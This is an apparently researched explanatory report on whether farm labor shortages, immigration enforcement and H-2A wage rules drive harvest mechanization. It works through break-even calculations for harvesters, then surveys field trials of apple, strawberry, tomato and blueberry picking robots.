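San's second model offers a possible reason. If a machine for cutting and trimming tender heads of lettuce would have cost more than the hand labor it replaced, even a large loss of workers would not have made it worth inventing. A patent also shows only that somebody had a new idea and paid to protect it. Inventors had received hundreds of patents on cotton pickers before any company sold one in quantity. A rise in the number of robotics patents or companies is similarly weak evidence that a working machine is close.

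### Floods and immigrants before 1940

Two earlier episodes had much the same result. In one, the Mississippi River flooded a large part of the South in 1927, and many Black families left the flooded counties and did not return. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu 2014) compared those counties with similar ones nearby that had stayed dry. Landowners in the flooded counties gradually modernized and used more capital. Landowners in the dry counties had the same opportunity, but they had plenty of low-paid workers and resisted Black workers' attempts to leave.

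The flood is a messier test than the end of the Bracero program because it damaged land and buildings as well as removing workers. Owners who had to rebuild may have bought better equipment for that reason alone. Mechanical cotton pickers were not on general sale for the first two decades after the flood, so the extra capital must have gone into other parts of the work. San notes that here, too, farmland lost value after the workers left.

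Lafortune, Tessada and González-Velosa studied the reverse case in 2015, using immigration to American farm areas between 1910 and 1940. According to Clemens and colleagues' summary, farms adapted to the new workers by changing both their technology and their mix of crops. Changing crops seems to have mattered only where the land suited several of them, which helps explain why growers respond differently to the same shortage. An owner whose land is good for both lettuce and grain can give up lettuce, which is cheaper than waiting for someone to invent a lettuce harvester.

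### The workers came back

The shortage of the mid-1960s did not last. Illegal migration from Mexico stayed low for several years after the Bracero program ended, then rose sharply in the early 1970s, and growers again had workers who would pick by hand. Even so, the number of patents San counted did not fall back, perhaps because inventors and companies had already committed to harvest machinery. But few new machines reached the fields.

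The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 penalized employers for the first time for knowingly hiring unauthorized workers. It also gave legal status to about a million people who had done seasonal farm work, and it created the H-2A visa by splitting an older program in two. Growers who might have faced a shortage under the new penalties kept a large workforce, and unauthorized migrants continued to arrive. The law therefore gave inventors little reason to expect a labor shortage.

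Since then the supply of new workers has shrunk for reasons that have little to do with farm policy. The Giannini Foundation (2024), which supports research on California agriculture, points to smaller populations and more schooling in the countries that used to send workers, and to tighter immigration enforcement. The average age of farm workers rose from 30 to 40 as fewer young people joined them.

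Growers have replaced many of the missing workers with guest workers. *Trump's farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the number of H-2A positions the government certifies has risen every year since 2012 and reached 398,258 in fiscal 2025. *H-2A Program Usage Continues to Accelerate*, by the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby, counts more than 250,000 in the first half of fiscal 2026, 17 percent more than a year earlier. Employers do not fill every certified position, but the program is now about the size of the Bracero program in the 1950s, when an average of 335,000 workers came each year.

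H-2A has no annual limit, so a grower who cannot find local workers can apply for more visas instead of buying a machine. Today's shortage is therefore a weaker incentive to invent machines than the one in 1965, when growers lost their guest workers and Congress was not going to bring them back. Guest workers are expensive, though, because employers must cover their housing and travel and pay them at least the Adverse Effect Wage Rate.

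That wage floor offers a more recent test. Until 2025 it varied by state or region, so farms on opposite sides of a state border often faced different rates. *Visa Regulations, Agricultural Employment, and Productivity* uses those differences to compare neighboring counties. Where the rate was 1 percent higher, farm machinery was worth 1.2 percent more, but the number of machines was the same. Growers apparently bought better or newer equipment instead of adding to what they had. The measure covers all farm machinery, including tractors, so it gives little indication of whether higher wages brought harvest robots sooner. The study also found no effect on farm employment, which fits the results from 1965.

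### Enforcement since 2002

Immigration enforcement can remove workers more abruptly than a wage rule. A federal program called 287(g) lets local police enforce immigration law, and counties joined it at different times. Kostandini, Mykerezi and Escalante (2014) used these differences in timing to study dozens of counties between 2002 and 2010. Fewer immigrants lived in the counties that joined, and farm wages, crop choices and profits there changed in ways consistent with a labor shortage.

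*Is ICE freezing US agriculture?* (Ifft and Jodlowski, 2022) followed up with farm survey data and found that farms in the counties that joined spent more on labor and fuel but farmed less land. The higher fuel spending suggests that they used their machines more, but machines and American-born workers did not fully replace the people who had left. Much the same happened after 1964 to crops that had no mechanical harvester. Local programs are also unlikely to lead to new inventions, because a machine maker needs customers across a whole industry, not just a few counties.

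The national shock could be much larger than the loss of the braceros. Braceros accounted for about 11 percent of the seasonal farm workforce in 1964, while unauthorized workers make up around 40 percent of hired crop workers today, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *agricultural labor outlook in 2026* (2026). Arrests also affect the workers who remain. The Samuel DuBois Cook Center's *Joaquín Alfredo-Angel Rubalcaba Co-Authors Study on Immigration Enforcement* describes research finding that unexpected surges in arrests cut non-citizen farm workers' weekly hours by as much as 23.1 percent in the month they occurred. A month-long drop can spoil a harvest, but it is too short for anyone to develop a machine in response.

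So far the government has not removed farm workers on anything like the scale of 1964. *Trump's immigration push has largely spared farms* (Siegler, 2026) found in September that the administration's crackdown had mostly not reached farms, though many farmers still could not find enough workers. That may be changing, as TriplePundit's *Farmers Say U.S. Immigration Policies Are Making Food More Expensive* (2026) reports that agents began targeting farm communities in Oklahoma, Kansas and Texas that same month.

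California growers who lost workers during raids cut production, relied more on contract labor and hired guest workers through the H-2A program, according to Mid Valley Times' *Survey finds raids impacted California farm production* (2026). Those growing fresh fruit and vegetables were the most likely to use H-2A. Martin and Rutledge, writing in the farm economics magazine Choices, expect continued enforcement to bring more machines and mechanical aids, but also more imports and more guest workers, whom growers can hire much sooner than they can get a machine that has yet to be developed.

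### Cheaper guest workers

While enforcement was making some workers scarcer, the Labor Department lowered the minimum pay for farmworkers on H-2A visas. In October 2025 it began basing that minimum on a survey of mostly nonfarm employers instead of a survey of farm wages. The new rule also created a lower tier of pay, which the department expected to cover 92 percent of H-2A jobs, and subtracted an allowance for housing. In California the minimum dropped from $19.97 an hour to $16.90, the state's own minimum wage. The department estimated that the change would move $2.46 billion a year from workers to employers.

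This works against the effect of enforcement on demand for harvest machines. California's wage cut was about 15 percent. If the relationship between wages and machinery in the border-county study also held for cuts, and for cuts this large, the state's farms would eventually own machinery worth about 18 percent less than they otherwise would. That is a rough extrapolation from small differences. Farm equipment lasts for years, so any change would take time to appear. The next national census of agriculture, which records the value of farm machinery, covers 2027.

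The cut may not last that long. On August 26, 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the new method was unlawful because the department had not reasonably considered whether it protected American workers, but left the lower rates in force until the department replaced them. The U.S. Department of Labor warned employers in *OFLC Announces Updates to Implementation of the H-2A Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026) that they might owe back pay for work done after September 2, but said that nobody owed any yet and that it would keep contesting the point. If it does not issue a new formula by December 30, the earlier rates return. Meanwhile, a House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would open H-2A to year-round farm jobs, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Using FY 2027 appropriations to build a deportation-to-guestworker pipeline*.

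A California grower deciding this winter whether to order a machine therefore does not know whether next season's minimum wage for guest workers will be near $17 or near $20 an hour. Tomato growers in 1965 did not face this uncertainty, because the workers were gone and the harvester was for sale.

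## When does a harvest machine pay?

A harvester pays only if the hand labor it saves is worth more than the cost of owning and running it, plus the value of the fruit it usually wastes or damages. The machine costs money every year, even if it stays in the barn, and using it adds the cost of fuel and a driver. A grower therefore needs to know more than next year's wage before ordering one.

### The break-even acreage

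On each acre, a grower who switches to a machine saves the cost of hand picking, but pays to run the machine and loses some of the crop's value. Over the whole farm, those net savings have to cover the yearly cost of owning the machine. The smallest farm for which they do is the break-even acreage:

A* = F / (H − M − L)

L = P × Y × (r + d − r × d)

- A* is the break-even acreage.
- F is the fixed cost of owning the machine for a year, including interest, insurance and its fall in value.
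- H is the cost of picking an acre by hand.
- M is the cost of running the machine on an acre.
- L is the crop value lost on each acre by using the machine.
- P is the price of a ton of hand-picked fruit.
- Y is the number of tons an acre yields when people pick it.
- r is the share of the fruit that the machine loses or ruins.
- d is the discount, as a share of the price, that buyers demand for machine-picked fruit.

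The last term in L, r × d, avoids counting a discount on fruit that was never sold.

Blueberry harvesters cost $200,000 to $300,000, according to Calvin and colleagues. Suppose a grower buys one for $250,000, expects it to last ten years and pays $10,000 a year in interest, so that the fixed cost, F, is $35,000 a year. If the machine saves $1,000 an acre after losses, the grower needs 35 acres to break even. If bruising cuts the saving to $250, the grower needs 140 acres, and if the saving falls to zero, the machine loses money on a farm of any size.

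Losses matter more when the fruit is valuable. In 2021 growers in the Southeast paid guest workers about 50 cents a pound to pick fresh blueberries. Machine picking leaves up to 20 percent fewer berries fit for fresh sale. At 20 percent, if the grower can sell all of those berries for processing, the loss equals the picking wage when the fresh price is $2.50 a pound above the processing price. The costs of the machine and of sorting lower that break-even difference.

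Losses can also be too small to matter. Martin's *Fruit and Vegetable Producer Responses to Higher Labor Costs* describes a $250,000 machine that cuts up to seven tons of baby lettuce an hour, replacing 140 workers. If it saves 27 cents a pound, as one manufacturer's estimate implies, it covers its purchase price in about 66 hours at full speed. By 2010, machines were already cutting 70 to 80 percent of the baby leaf crop, according to the USDA's Economic Research Service (2010).

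Whether a harvester pays depends on the acreage the grower expects to harvest, which may be less than the acreage planted. In 2019 California growers left about 200,000 tons of wine grapes unpicked because they could not find buyers. The wine trade site Vinetur reported that growers abandoned tens of thousands of acres after the 2025 harvest. The owner of a harvester still has to pay F in a year when grapes go unpicked.

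### Why Napa still picks by hand

In 2020 machines harvested almost all the wine grapes in California's San Joaquin Valley for about $325 an acre. Some growers in Napa and Sonoma counties paid $1,500 to $2,000 an acre for hand picking. If the $325 covers both owning and running the machine, as a contractor's charge would, those growers would save $1,175 to $1,675 an acre by hiring one at that price.

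The saving is small compared with the value of Napa's grapes. In 2019 growers there received an average of $5,769 a ton for 159,721 tons. Napa has roughly 45,000 acres of vineyard, so the yield was about 3.5 tons an acre and the crop was worth about $20,000 an acre. If the machine loses no fruit, the discount that cancels the saving is:

d* = (H − C) / (P × Y)

Here C is the contractor's charge per acre. The table keeps Napa's yield and picking costs the same and changes only the grape price.

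| Grape price | Price per ton | Crop value per acre at 3.5 tons | Discount that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napa average, 2019 | $5,769 | $20,190 | 6 to 8% |
| Some Napa Cabernet in the 2019 glut | $1,500 | $5,250 | 22 to 32% |
| Fresno average, 2020 | $301 | $1,050 | None: picking costs more than the crop is worth |

If a Napa winery paid 8 percent less for machine-picked grapes, the discount would wipe out even the largest saving. At higher yields, a smaller discount would do the same. California's average yield in 2024 was about 5.2 tons an acre, calculated by dividing the tonnage in USDA NASS's *California Preliminary Grape Crush Report* (2025) by the 550,000 bearing acres in the California Department of Food and Agriculture's *California Grape Acreage Report, 2024 Summary* (2025). At that yield and Napa's average price, a discount of 4 to 6 percent would wipe out the saving.

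Fresno growers get higher yields than Napa growers and probably pay pickers less per ton. San Joaquin vineyards often produce ten tons an acre or more. Pickers earn a rate per ton, so a heavier crop costs more per acre to pick by hand, while the machine's cost per acre stays the same. At ten tons an acre, the machine costs about $33 a ton. Hand picking in Napa costs $430 to $570 a ton, more than Fresno's grapes sell for.

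Machines can also pick at night and remove stems and leaves in the field, which saves the winery work. The university's fully mechanized Napa vineyard produces better fruit than hand work does, so the discount may depend on what winemakers and their customers believe rather than on the grapes. Those beliefs could change quickly, or last as long as customers will pay for hand picking. Grape growers on the North Coast, which includes Napa and Sonoma, also have smaller farms, averaging 36 acres against more than 140 in the San Joaquin Valley, so fewer of them could justify buying a machine.

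### Reapers and tractors

The economic historian Paul David used the same kind of calculation in *The Mechanization of Reaping in the Ante-Bellum Midwest* (1966) to explain why farmers bought few reapers in the two decades after the machine's invention in the 1830s and then bought many in the mid-1850s. He argued that a reaper paid only on farms with enough grain. As wages rose relative to the price of a reaper, the acreage needed fell from about 46 acres to about 35. Farmers were also planting more grain, so more of them had enough to justify buying one.

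Alan Olmstead objected in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture* (1975) that David had treated each farm as if it had to own its reaper and use it alone. In practice, farmers shared reapers and hired them out, so a farm below the threshold could still use one. Olmstead also argued that David had overlooked how much the reaper had improved.

Farmers can share a machine to spread its fixed cost over more acres. If it can cover K acres in a season, that cost can fall as low as F/K per acre, no matter how many farms the acres belong to. The machine can pay for its owner, whether a farmer or a contractor, when F/K is less than H − M − L. The harvest season limits how many acres a machine can cover, because neighbors' grain ripens at about the same time. A machine can cover more if it can work at night or follow the harvest from one region to another. A robot that could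 do a different job after the harvest would spread its cost even further.

Tractors also replaced horses slowly. Most farms still had none decades after the first ones went on sale. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri reproduced the slow spread of tractors between 1910 and 1960 with a model in which farmers had enough credit and information and chose the most profitable method. They disagreed with some economists who see such delays as evidence that farmers lacked credit or information.

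Manuelli and Seshadri gave two reasons for the slow adoption of tractors. Early tractors were poor but kept improving, and farm wages stayed low until the 1940s. Horses needed more labor than tractors did, but that labor was cheap. They gave more weight to wages than to quality. Their result shows that slow adoption alone doesn't prove that farmers were stubborn. It doesn't prove that credit was unimportant, because a model can match the timing for the wrong reasons. Buyers of farm robots have a similar reason to wait if next year's model will be much better.

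### The raisin puzzle

Raisins are harder to explain this way. Traditionally, workers cut bunches of grapes and laid them on paper trays between the vines, where they dried in the sun for two to three weeks. Growers had to wait until the grapes were sweet enough, but pick them early enough to dry before it rained. Martin estimates that this harvest employed 45,000 to 50,000 people for six to eight weeks.

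The continuous-tray system needs far fewer workers. About a week before the harvest, they cut the canes that hold the grapes so that the stems dry and become brittle. A modified wine grape harvester then knocks the fruit off, and another machine spreads it on a long strip of paper to dry. Labor costs are 83 percent lower than with individual trays, and yields are similar. Even so, machines harvested only 30 percent of California's raisin acreage in 2019.

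Part of the answer is that the 83 percent applies only to labor. *Sample Costs to Produce Grapes for Raisins* (Vasquez, Fidelibus and colleagues, 2006) reports that contractors charged about $425 to $500 an acre for the whole machine harvest, from cutting the canes to delivering full bins. *Sample Costs to Establish a Vineyard and Produce Grapes for Raisins* (Peacock, Vasquez and colleagues, 2006) gives a hand-picking cost of 35 cents a tray and a time of 15 hours per ton of raisins. At two tons an acre and about 40 trays an hour, picking cost roughly $420 an acre. Hand growers also paid people to roll up the trays and box the raisins, so the machine probably saved most of that extra cost but little more. Growing Produce's *Mechanization Of The Raisin Industry* describes the continuous tray as only slightly cheaper than the traditional method.

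Switching also brought other costs, because harvesters can break old wooden trellis stakes. Vasquez and colleagues allowed $25,000 for repairs and replacement vines on a 100-acre vineyard, mostly in the first two years. Growers around Fresno, where housing is cheap, generally found enough pickers without using many guest workers. In 2020 they were paying about 35 cents a tray, roughly the same as in 2006, although the 2006 rate may have included a contractor's fee.

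The dried-on-the-vine system offers a bigger gain but costs much more, because it needs new vines and trellises. A vineyard designed for it can produce four or five tons an acre instead of two. In AgNet West's *California Raisin Leaders on Trade, Water & Future* (2025), Dwayne Cardoza of the Raisin Bargaining Association put the cost of the new vineyards at $15,000 to $20,000 an acre, not counting the land. Growers' asking price that year was $2,020 a ton.

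At that price, the extra two or three tons would bring in about $4,000 to $6,000 an acre each year. New vines produce no fruit for their first two years, which would cost about $8,000 an acre in lost sales. Recovering the investment would take roughly four to seven full harvests, not counting interest and any extra growing costs. In the early 2000s, 60 percent of raisin growers were over 60, and the average farm had 70 acres. Replanting 70 acres would cost $1.05 million to $1.4 million at 2025 prices, and a grower close to retirement might reasonably refuse to spend that much.

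Some growers replant with almonds instead. Machines already harvest almonds, so a raisin grower who switches no longer needs a picking crew or a raisin harvester. California's producing almond acreage rose from 510,000 in 2000 to 1.18 million in 2019. Competition from Turkey, which produces raisins at much lower cost, also discouraged investment in the crop. Raisin imports rose from 5 to 11 percent of the US supply over the same two decades.

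Falling sales also limit the new system. In AgNet West's *Kalem Barsarian Sounds the Alarm on the Future of California Raisins*, the bargaining association's former chief executive put a recent season's shipments at roughly 170,000 tons. At four tons an acre, 42,500 acres could supply all of that, less than half of California's remaining raisin acreage. One grower can gain by doubling the yield, but if every grower did, many would have no buyers.

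### How many raisins do machines harvest now?

Estimates of the share of California raisin grapes harvested by machine vary widely. USDA ERS estimated in 2010 that the share rose from 1 percent in 2000 to 45 percent in 2007, and Martin cites estimates of up to half in 2010. But USDA NASS's *2013 California Raisin Grape Mechanical Harvest Report* (2014) puts it at only 16 percent of acreage. The 2014 edition (2015) gives 26 percent, and the 2021 edition (2022) gives 31 percent.

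| Year | Machine-harvested acres | Machine-harvested share | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Not given | 45% of the crop | Estimate by USDA ERS |
| 2013 | 31,483 | 16% of acreage | Grower survey |
| 2014 | 48,265 | 26% of acreage | Grower survey |
| 2019 | 44,072 | 30% of acreage | Grower survey |
| 2021 | 41,502 | 31% of acreage | Grower survey |
| Early 2024 | Not given | About two-thirds of the industry | Hearing testimony |

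The most recent figure comes from *General Introduction* (Schutz 2024), testimony to a federal hearing by Monte Schutz, chairman of the Raisin Administrative Committee, a body of growers and packers. He said that hand harvest, continuous tray and dried-on-the-vine each made up about a third of the industry. The last two use machines, so on his figure of 98,000 acres, machines would have harvested about 65,000 acres, almost 24,000 more than the 2021 survey found.

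The survey's figure may be too low, because it counted only growers who reported their harvest method. Schutz's estimate, given in thirds, is rough. The share would be lower, at 42 percent, if machine acreage had stayed at its 2021 level while the industry shrank to 98,000 acres. The current share is therefore probably between two-fifths and two-thirds. No newer official data are available to settle it, because the committee has stopped paying for the raisin part of the state's acreage survey.

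Between 2014 and 2021 the machines' share rose by five points even though the acreage they harvested fell by 14 percent, because hand-harvested acreage fell faster, by about a third. Land IQ (2024), a mapping company that measured the vineyards, notes that reported raisin acreage was roughly steady from 1984 to 2000 and then fell by about 6,850 acres a year. Many growers were pulling out their vines, so a forecaster who saw only the rising share might wrongly conclude that growers were buying more harvesters.

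### When the crop moves abroad

Growers who can't afford either hand picking or a machine may stop growing the crop. Imports make this more likely by holding down prices, so growers can't charge more to cover higher wages. In 2020 Mexico's minimum wage was about $5.80 a day, a tenth of eight hours' pay at the US federal minimum.

Asparagus growers faced this problem without a machine. The spears come up over several months, and in warm weather a field may need cutting every day. Engineers tried and failed to build a selective harvester, and American growers lost market share to Mexico and Peru. American growers produced 46 percent less asparagus in 2005–07 than in 1990–92, according to Calvin and colleagues. Imports supplied 61 percent of the US market in 2000–02 and 98 percent by 2017–19. In 2010, USDA ERS warned that asparagus growers would lose market share as wages rose unless someone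 found a way to mechanize the work.

Green onions took a similar path, with imports reaching 93 percent of US supply in 2017–19. Raspberries may be following, as US production fell by 33 percent between 2013 and 2020 while imports rose by 237 percent.

Once most of a crop has moved abroad, a harvester has few potential buyers left in the United States. It could still sell in Mexico or Peru, but it would have to compete with workers who earn much less. An inventor who built a good asparagus harvester today would therefore have a weaker business than one who built it in 1990.

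Imports can rise without hurting domestic growers, because they often arrive in the months when American fields are idle. Mexican avocados took over most of the US market, but year-round supply raised demand so much that California's growers stayed profitable. In 2021 the US International Trade Commission ruled that blueberry imports had not seriously injured American growers, although imports had risen almost ninefold since 2000–02.

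The US strawberry harvest could be mechanized or move to Mexico. Imports rose from 7 percent of the US fresh supply in 2000–02 to 17 percent in 2017–19. Four firms market most of the fresh crop, and they work with growers who farm in both California and Mexico. These firms can compare the cost of a robot in California with the cost of a picker in Mexico, so rising wages in California may move the harvest to Mexico before they make a robot worth buying. Rising wages in Mexico would make the robot more competitive.

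### Cheap aids make robots harder to sell

A mechanical aid can also reduce the cost of hand picking. Calvin and colleagues warn that durable, inexpensive aids may slow full mechanization. In the break-even formula, an aid lowers H, so a harvester saves less on each acre and needs more acres to pay for itself.

In strawberry fields on flat ground around Oxnard, California, slow-moving conveyor belts travel ahead of the pickers, who put full trays on them instead of carrying the trays to the end of the row. In a 2003 study that Calvin and colleagues cite, a belt cost about $1,200 for a six-day week and let 15 workers do the work of 25, which saved $5,000 in wages.

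Those figures imply that each worker earned about $500 a week, so the original crew cost $12,500. With the belt, the total was $7,500 in wages plus $1,200, or $8,700. To save money, a robot that replaced the whole crew would have to cost less than $12,500 a week on a field without a belt, but less than $8,700 on a field with one. Although the belt doesn't pick berries, it cut the most a robot maker could charge by 30 percent. By 2008, according to Martin, 250 belts were in use, each costing $115,000, and most were in Ventura County, where Oxnard is.

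Harvest aids do not spread automatically either. Apple platforms had been on sale since the 1990s, but Choices reports that only 11 percent of Washington apple growers surveyed for a 2015 study used them. Growers' main reason was that the platforms did not fit their orchards. Adoption stayed low even after growers planted trees that suited platforms, because everyone on a platform has to work at about the slowest picker's speed. The fastest pickers often prefer ladders, which let them earn their own piece rate instead of sharing one with a group. In the strawberry fields around Salinas and Watsonville, hills made conveyor belts less practical, and growers and workers argued over how much the pay per tray should fall.

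Choices uses such cases to argue that comparing wages with the price of a machine is only a first step. A typical budget cannot represent every farm, and it usually leaves out the cost of redesigning the orchard and the work. A grower may also cut costs and still lose to cheaper competitors. A machine will not pay on any farm if the break-even formula, H − M − L, gives a negative number, but for these reasons a positive number does not mean that growers will buy it.

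Some newer aids avoid the problem of matching workers' speeds. In table grape vineyards, small robots carry full tubs from the pickers to the packers, replacing wheelbarrows. In 2020 field tests, where one robot served six workers, crews with the robots packed 25 percent more boxes when they worked full rows and more than 40 percent more when they used a central packing station.

These carts now make harvesters harder to sell, but they could eventually help introduce them. Their developers want to have them record yields along the rows, and then to add an arm that cuts bunches of grapes and puts them into tubs. Platforms may help robots too, because they give growers another reason to plant the flat, trellised orchards that picking robots need. But the robots would still have to cost less than a crew that already has the carts or platforms.

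## What can farm robots do now?

Farms use robots every day to milk cows, kill weeds and treat strawberry plants for disease. Robots that pick fresh fruit are mostly still in trials. They leave too much fruit behind, and most work too slowly to compete with a hand crew.

### How a picking robot works

Besides finding ripe fruit, a picking robot has to plan a path to it, detach it and put it down without bruising it. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* describes a robot, built by researchers at Michigan State University and the US Department of Agriculture, that demonstrates most of these steps.

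A tractor pulls the robot along the row on a trailer and stops at each tree. A camera records color and distance, and software marks the apples and estimates their centers. The software ignores any apple that neither arm can reach and assigns the higher ones to the upper arm. Each arm stops about 10 centimeters short of its apple, then moves a soft suction cup forward in a straight line. Once the cup has sealed, the arm twists to break the stem and pulls back. Pressure sensors show whether the cup still holds the apple. If it does, the arm drops the apple on a foam-covered slope, and conveyors carry it to a bin. If not, the arm goes on to another apple.

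This robot picks every apple it can reach, without judging ripeness. Robots for crops that ripen unevenly usually judge ripeness by color, which is easier than finding the fruit. *CLASP* (Xia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on photographs of blueberry bushes. It confused ripe and unripe berries only 3 percent of the time, but failed to detect 20 percent of the ripe ones.

Cameras also locate fruit less accurately from farther away. In measurements that Xia and colleagues cite, a depth camera's typical error grew from 3 millimeters at 30 centimeters to 25 millimeters, more than the width of a blueberry, at 1.5 meters. Many robots therefore carry a second camera next to the gripper.

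### From seconds per fruit to cost per kilogram

Trials report several measures, and a robot can do well on one while failing on another.

- The share of fruit found is the proportion of the ripe fruit that the robot locates and can reach.
- Pick success (S) is the proportion of attempts that end with a fruit in the container. Some trials count each fruit once, however many tries it took, which gives a higher number.
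- Seconds per attempt (T) is the average time between attempts for the whole machine, including all its arms.
- Damage (D) is the proportion of picked fruit that is too bruised or cut to sell.
- Hours between failures, together with the time each repair takes, determine uptime (U), the share of the working day when the robot runs.
- Cost per kilogram is the daily cost of the machine and its operators divided by the kilograms of sound fruit.

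If the robot is on duty for H hours a day, then:

sound fruit per day = 3,600 × H × U × S × (1 − D) / T

The share of fruit found is missing from the formula because it mainly determines how much fruit people still have to pick afterward.

*Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the Michigan State robot had a success rate of about 80 percent in 2024 field trials and took 5.97 seconds per attempt. With one arm it took 8.29 seconds, so the second arm saved only 28 percent of the time. Suppose the robot works ten hours a day, runs 90 percent of that time and damages 5 percent of the apples. It would pick about 4,100 sound apples a day, or roughly 825 kilograms at 200 grams each, even if moving between trees took no time.

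If we also assume that owning the machine costs $35,000 a year, the harvest lasts 60 days and an operator earns $20 an hour, the robot would cost about $780 a day, or 95 cents a kilogram. Washington growers received an average of about 83 cents a kilogram for fresh apples in the three seasons from 2017, so picking would cost more than the apples were worth. Working 20 hours a day would lower the cost to about 60 cents, which is still most of the price.

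Stavros Vougioukas, an engineer interviewed by UC Davis, considered hidden fruit an even bigger obstacle than speed, because a robot can't pick the 30 percent of a crop that its cameras can't see.

### Strawberries

Estimates of how fast people pick strawberries vary widely. *A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* (2025) gives 1.2 seconds a berry for the fastest pickers, who can keep that up for no more than four hours. ASME gives five to six seconds. Pickers on California crews typically fill eight or nine trays an hour, which is 29 to 33 kilograms, or about three seconds a berry if berries weigh 25 grams. That rate includes packing and walking, so it is probably the fairest one to compare with a robot's.

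A robot that works 20 hours a day can match a person's daily output at a slower pace. A person who picks a berry every three seconds for eight hours picks 9,600, and the robot could pick that many at one berry every seven and a half seconds.

Robots in open fields are much slower than this. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) built one, SHIVAA, for strawberries grown in ordinary outdoor rows. DFKI's *Robots in strawberry fields* describes the robot's first public field trial, held in August 2025 at Erdbeerhof Glantz, a German farm. The farm's managing director said about 60 percent of the work in its crops was done by hand and that costs were "getting out of control".

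In tests on commercial farms over two seasons, SHIVAA succeeded on 71 percent of its attempts and damaged 8 percent of the berries it picked. It collected 57 percent of the available berries in one pass and 81 percent in two. It picked 3.2 kilograms an hour, about a tenth of a California picker's rate. Its developers calculate that a faster arm, a perfect harvest rate and a second arm would together raise that to 30 kilograms, about what one picker manages now.

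Researchers at Washington State University and in China added a fan to a berry-picking robot to blow aside the leaves that hide the fruit. In outdoor trials in Huizhou, China, the fan raised the share of berries picked from 58.1 to 73.9 percent, according to ASME. The robot took about 20 seconds per berry, according to GeekWire's *WSU researchers develop an AI robot that uses a puff of air*. The lead author, Zixuan He, called the robot a supplement for farms short of workers rather than a replacement for them.

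Greenhouses that grow strawberries on raised tables suit robots better, because the robot doesn't have to reach down to the ground. *HarvestFlex* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 89 percent success and 8.3 seconds a pick for a robot with conventional software in a commercial greenhouse in Beijing. Allowing for failed picks, the robot would harvest a berry about every 9.3 seconds, not far from the break-even rate for a 20-hour day.

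Companies report better results than researchers do. AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race* quotes the cofounder of DailyRobotics, an Israeli startup, as saying that its two-armed robot picks about 30 kilograms an hour in the field, two to three times as fast as people. But the average California picker also harvests about 30 kilograms an hour. The robot could still save a lot of labor if, as the cofounder says, one operator can manage eight of them. The Packer's *Harvest CROO touts commercially viable automated strawberry harvesting* reports that another developer, Harvest CROO, announced that it had matched human performance in Florida field trials.

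### Apples

In October 2025 the Michigan State team tested its newer robot in two commercial orchards in Washington, one with trees grown as a flat wall of fruit and the other with tall, narrow trees. The robot succeeded in 80.0 percent of 1,738 attempts to pick an apple, with each arm taking an average of 7.53 seconds. The 2024 robot had a similar success rate, but apples that took it several tries were counted as single successes, so the newer robot is probably better than a comparison of the two rates suggests.

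The robot tried only apples within its reach, so it picked less than 80 percent of the crop. The team also excluded stops where it was still calibrating or tuning the robot. Leaves hid some apples and blocked the suction cup on others. Pruning greatly affects how often this happens. An earlier robot from the same group picked 82.4 percent in a well-pruned orchard and 65.2 percent in a dense one, using the same detection software.

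The researchers compared robotic and hand picking for damage but not for speed. They inspected apples from one of the Washington orchards after a month in cold storage.

| How the apples were picked | Bruised | Skin punctured |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| By robot, arms at 95% of full speed | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| By robot, arms at 60% of full speed | 4.9% | 19.1% |

The slower arms did more damage, which is odd, but with fewer than 200 apples in each group the difference may be chance. About a third of the robot's apples lost their stems. In separate tests in Michigan, the damage depended on the variety. The robot's EverCrisp apples earned the top grade as often as hand-picked ones that went through the same conveyors, but only 84.7 percent of its Pink Lady apples did, compared with 98.6 percent of the hand-picked ones.

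Clarridge (2026), in *Washington's next apple pickers could be robots with vacuum-powered fingers*, reports that a new site in Washington's Yakima Valley will test farm robots in real orchards from spring 2027. More orchard results should follow.

### Greenhouse tomatoes

Takuya Fujinaga, an engineer at Osaka Metropolitan University, studied how a robot could estimate its chance of picking a tomato before trying. Tomatoes grow in bunches that ripen unevenly, so the gripper has to reach a ripe fruit past stems and other tomatoes. Fujinaga's robot runs on rails in a sunlit greenhouse and has a three-fingered gripper. He recorded its successes and failures and used them to fit a formula that estimates the chance of success from camera images.

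According to the university's Japanese announcement, *ロボットがトマトの収穫しやすさを見極める？* (2025), the robot was more likely to fail when an obstacle was in front of the tomato and more likely to succeed when a stalk was visible above it. The robot can use estimates of its chance of success to choose whether to approach from the front, the left or the right.

A robot picked 81 percent of the tomatoes it tried, according to Osaka Metropolitan University's *RoboCrop* (2025). About a quarter of those successes came from the side after an attempt from the front had failed, so the front approach alone would probably have picked only about 61 percent. The university's announcements don't give the number of tomatoes tried or a human picker's speed, so the result is hard to compare with others. The journal *Smart Agricultural Technology* published the study in October 2025.

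Fujinaga expects robots to pick the easy tomatoes and people to pick the rest. He notes that after almost 40 years of research, harvesting robots are still not widely used.

Another Japanese team had less success in a commercial greenhouse. In *Development of a Tomato Harvesting Robot* (Kuga, Yokoue et al., 2026), the robot worked continuously through 200 bunches. Its suction gripper succeeded 68 percent of the time, but the robot harvested only 45 percent of the 159 tomatoes it targeted. In Germany, prototypes from the Polybot project already pick vine tomatoes as fast as people do, according to *Pioneer Vine Tomato*, from the federal agency SPRIND. SPRIND funds the project, so it has a reason to be optimistic.

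### Blueberries

Blueberries are too small and crowded for a robot to pick one by one at a useful speed. Xia and colleagues built a gripper that copies how people use a thumb to rub several berries loose at once. It closes two soft rolling bands around a cluster and pulls with a controlled force. In the field, ripe berries came off at an average pull of 0.66 newtons and unripe ones at 2.47, so a force in between removes mostly ripe fruit. The cotton picker's spindle also relied on a physical difference between ripe and unripe crop.

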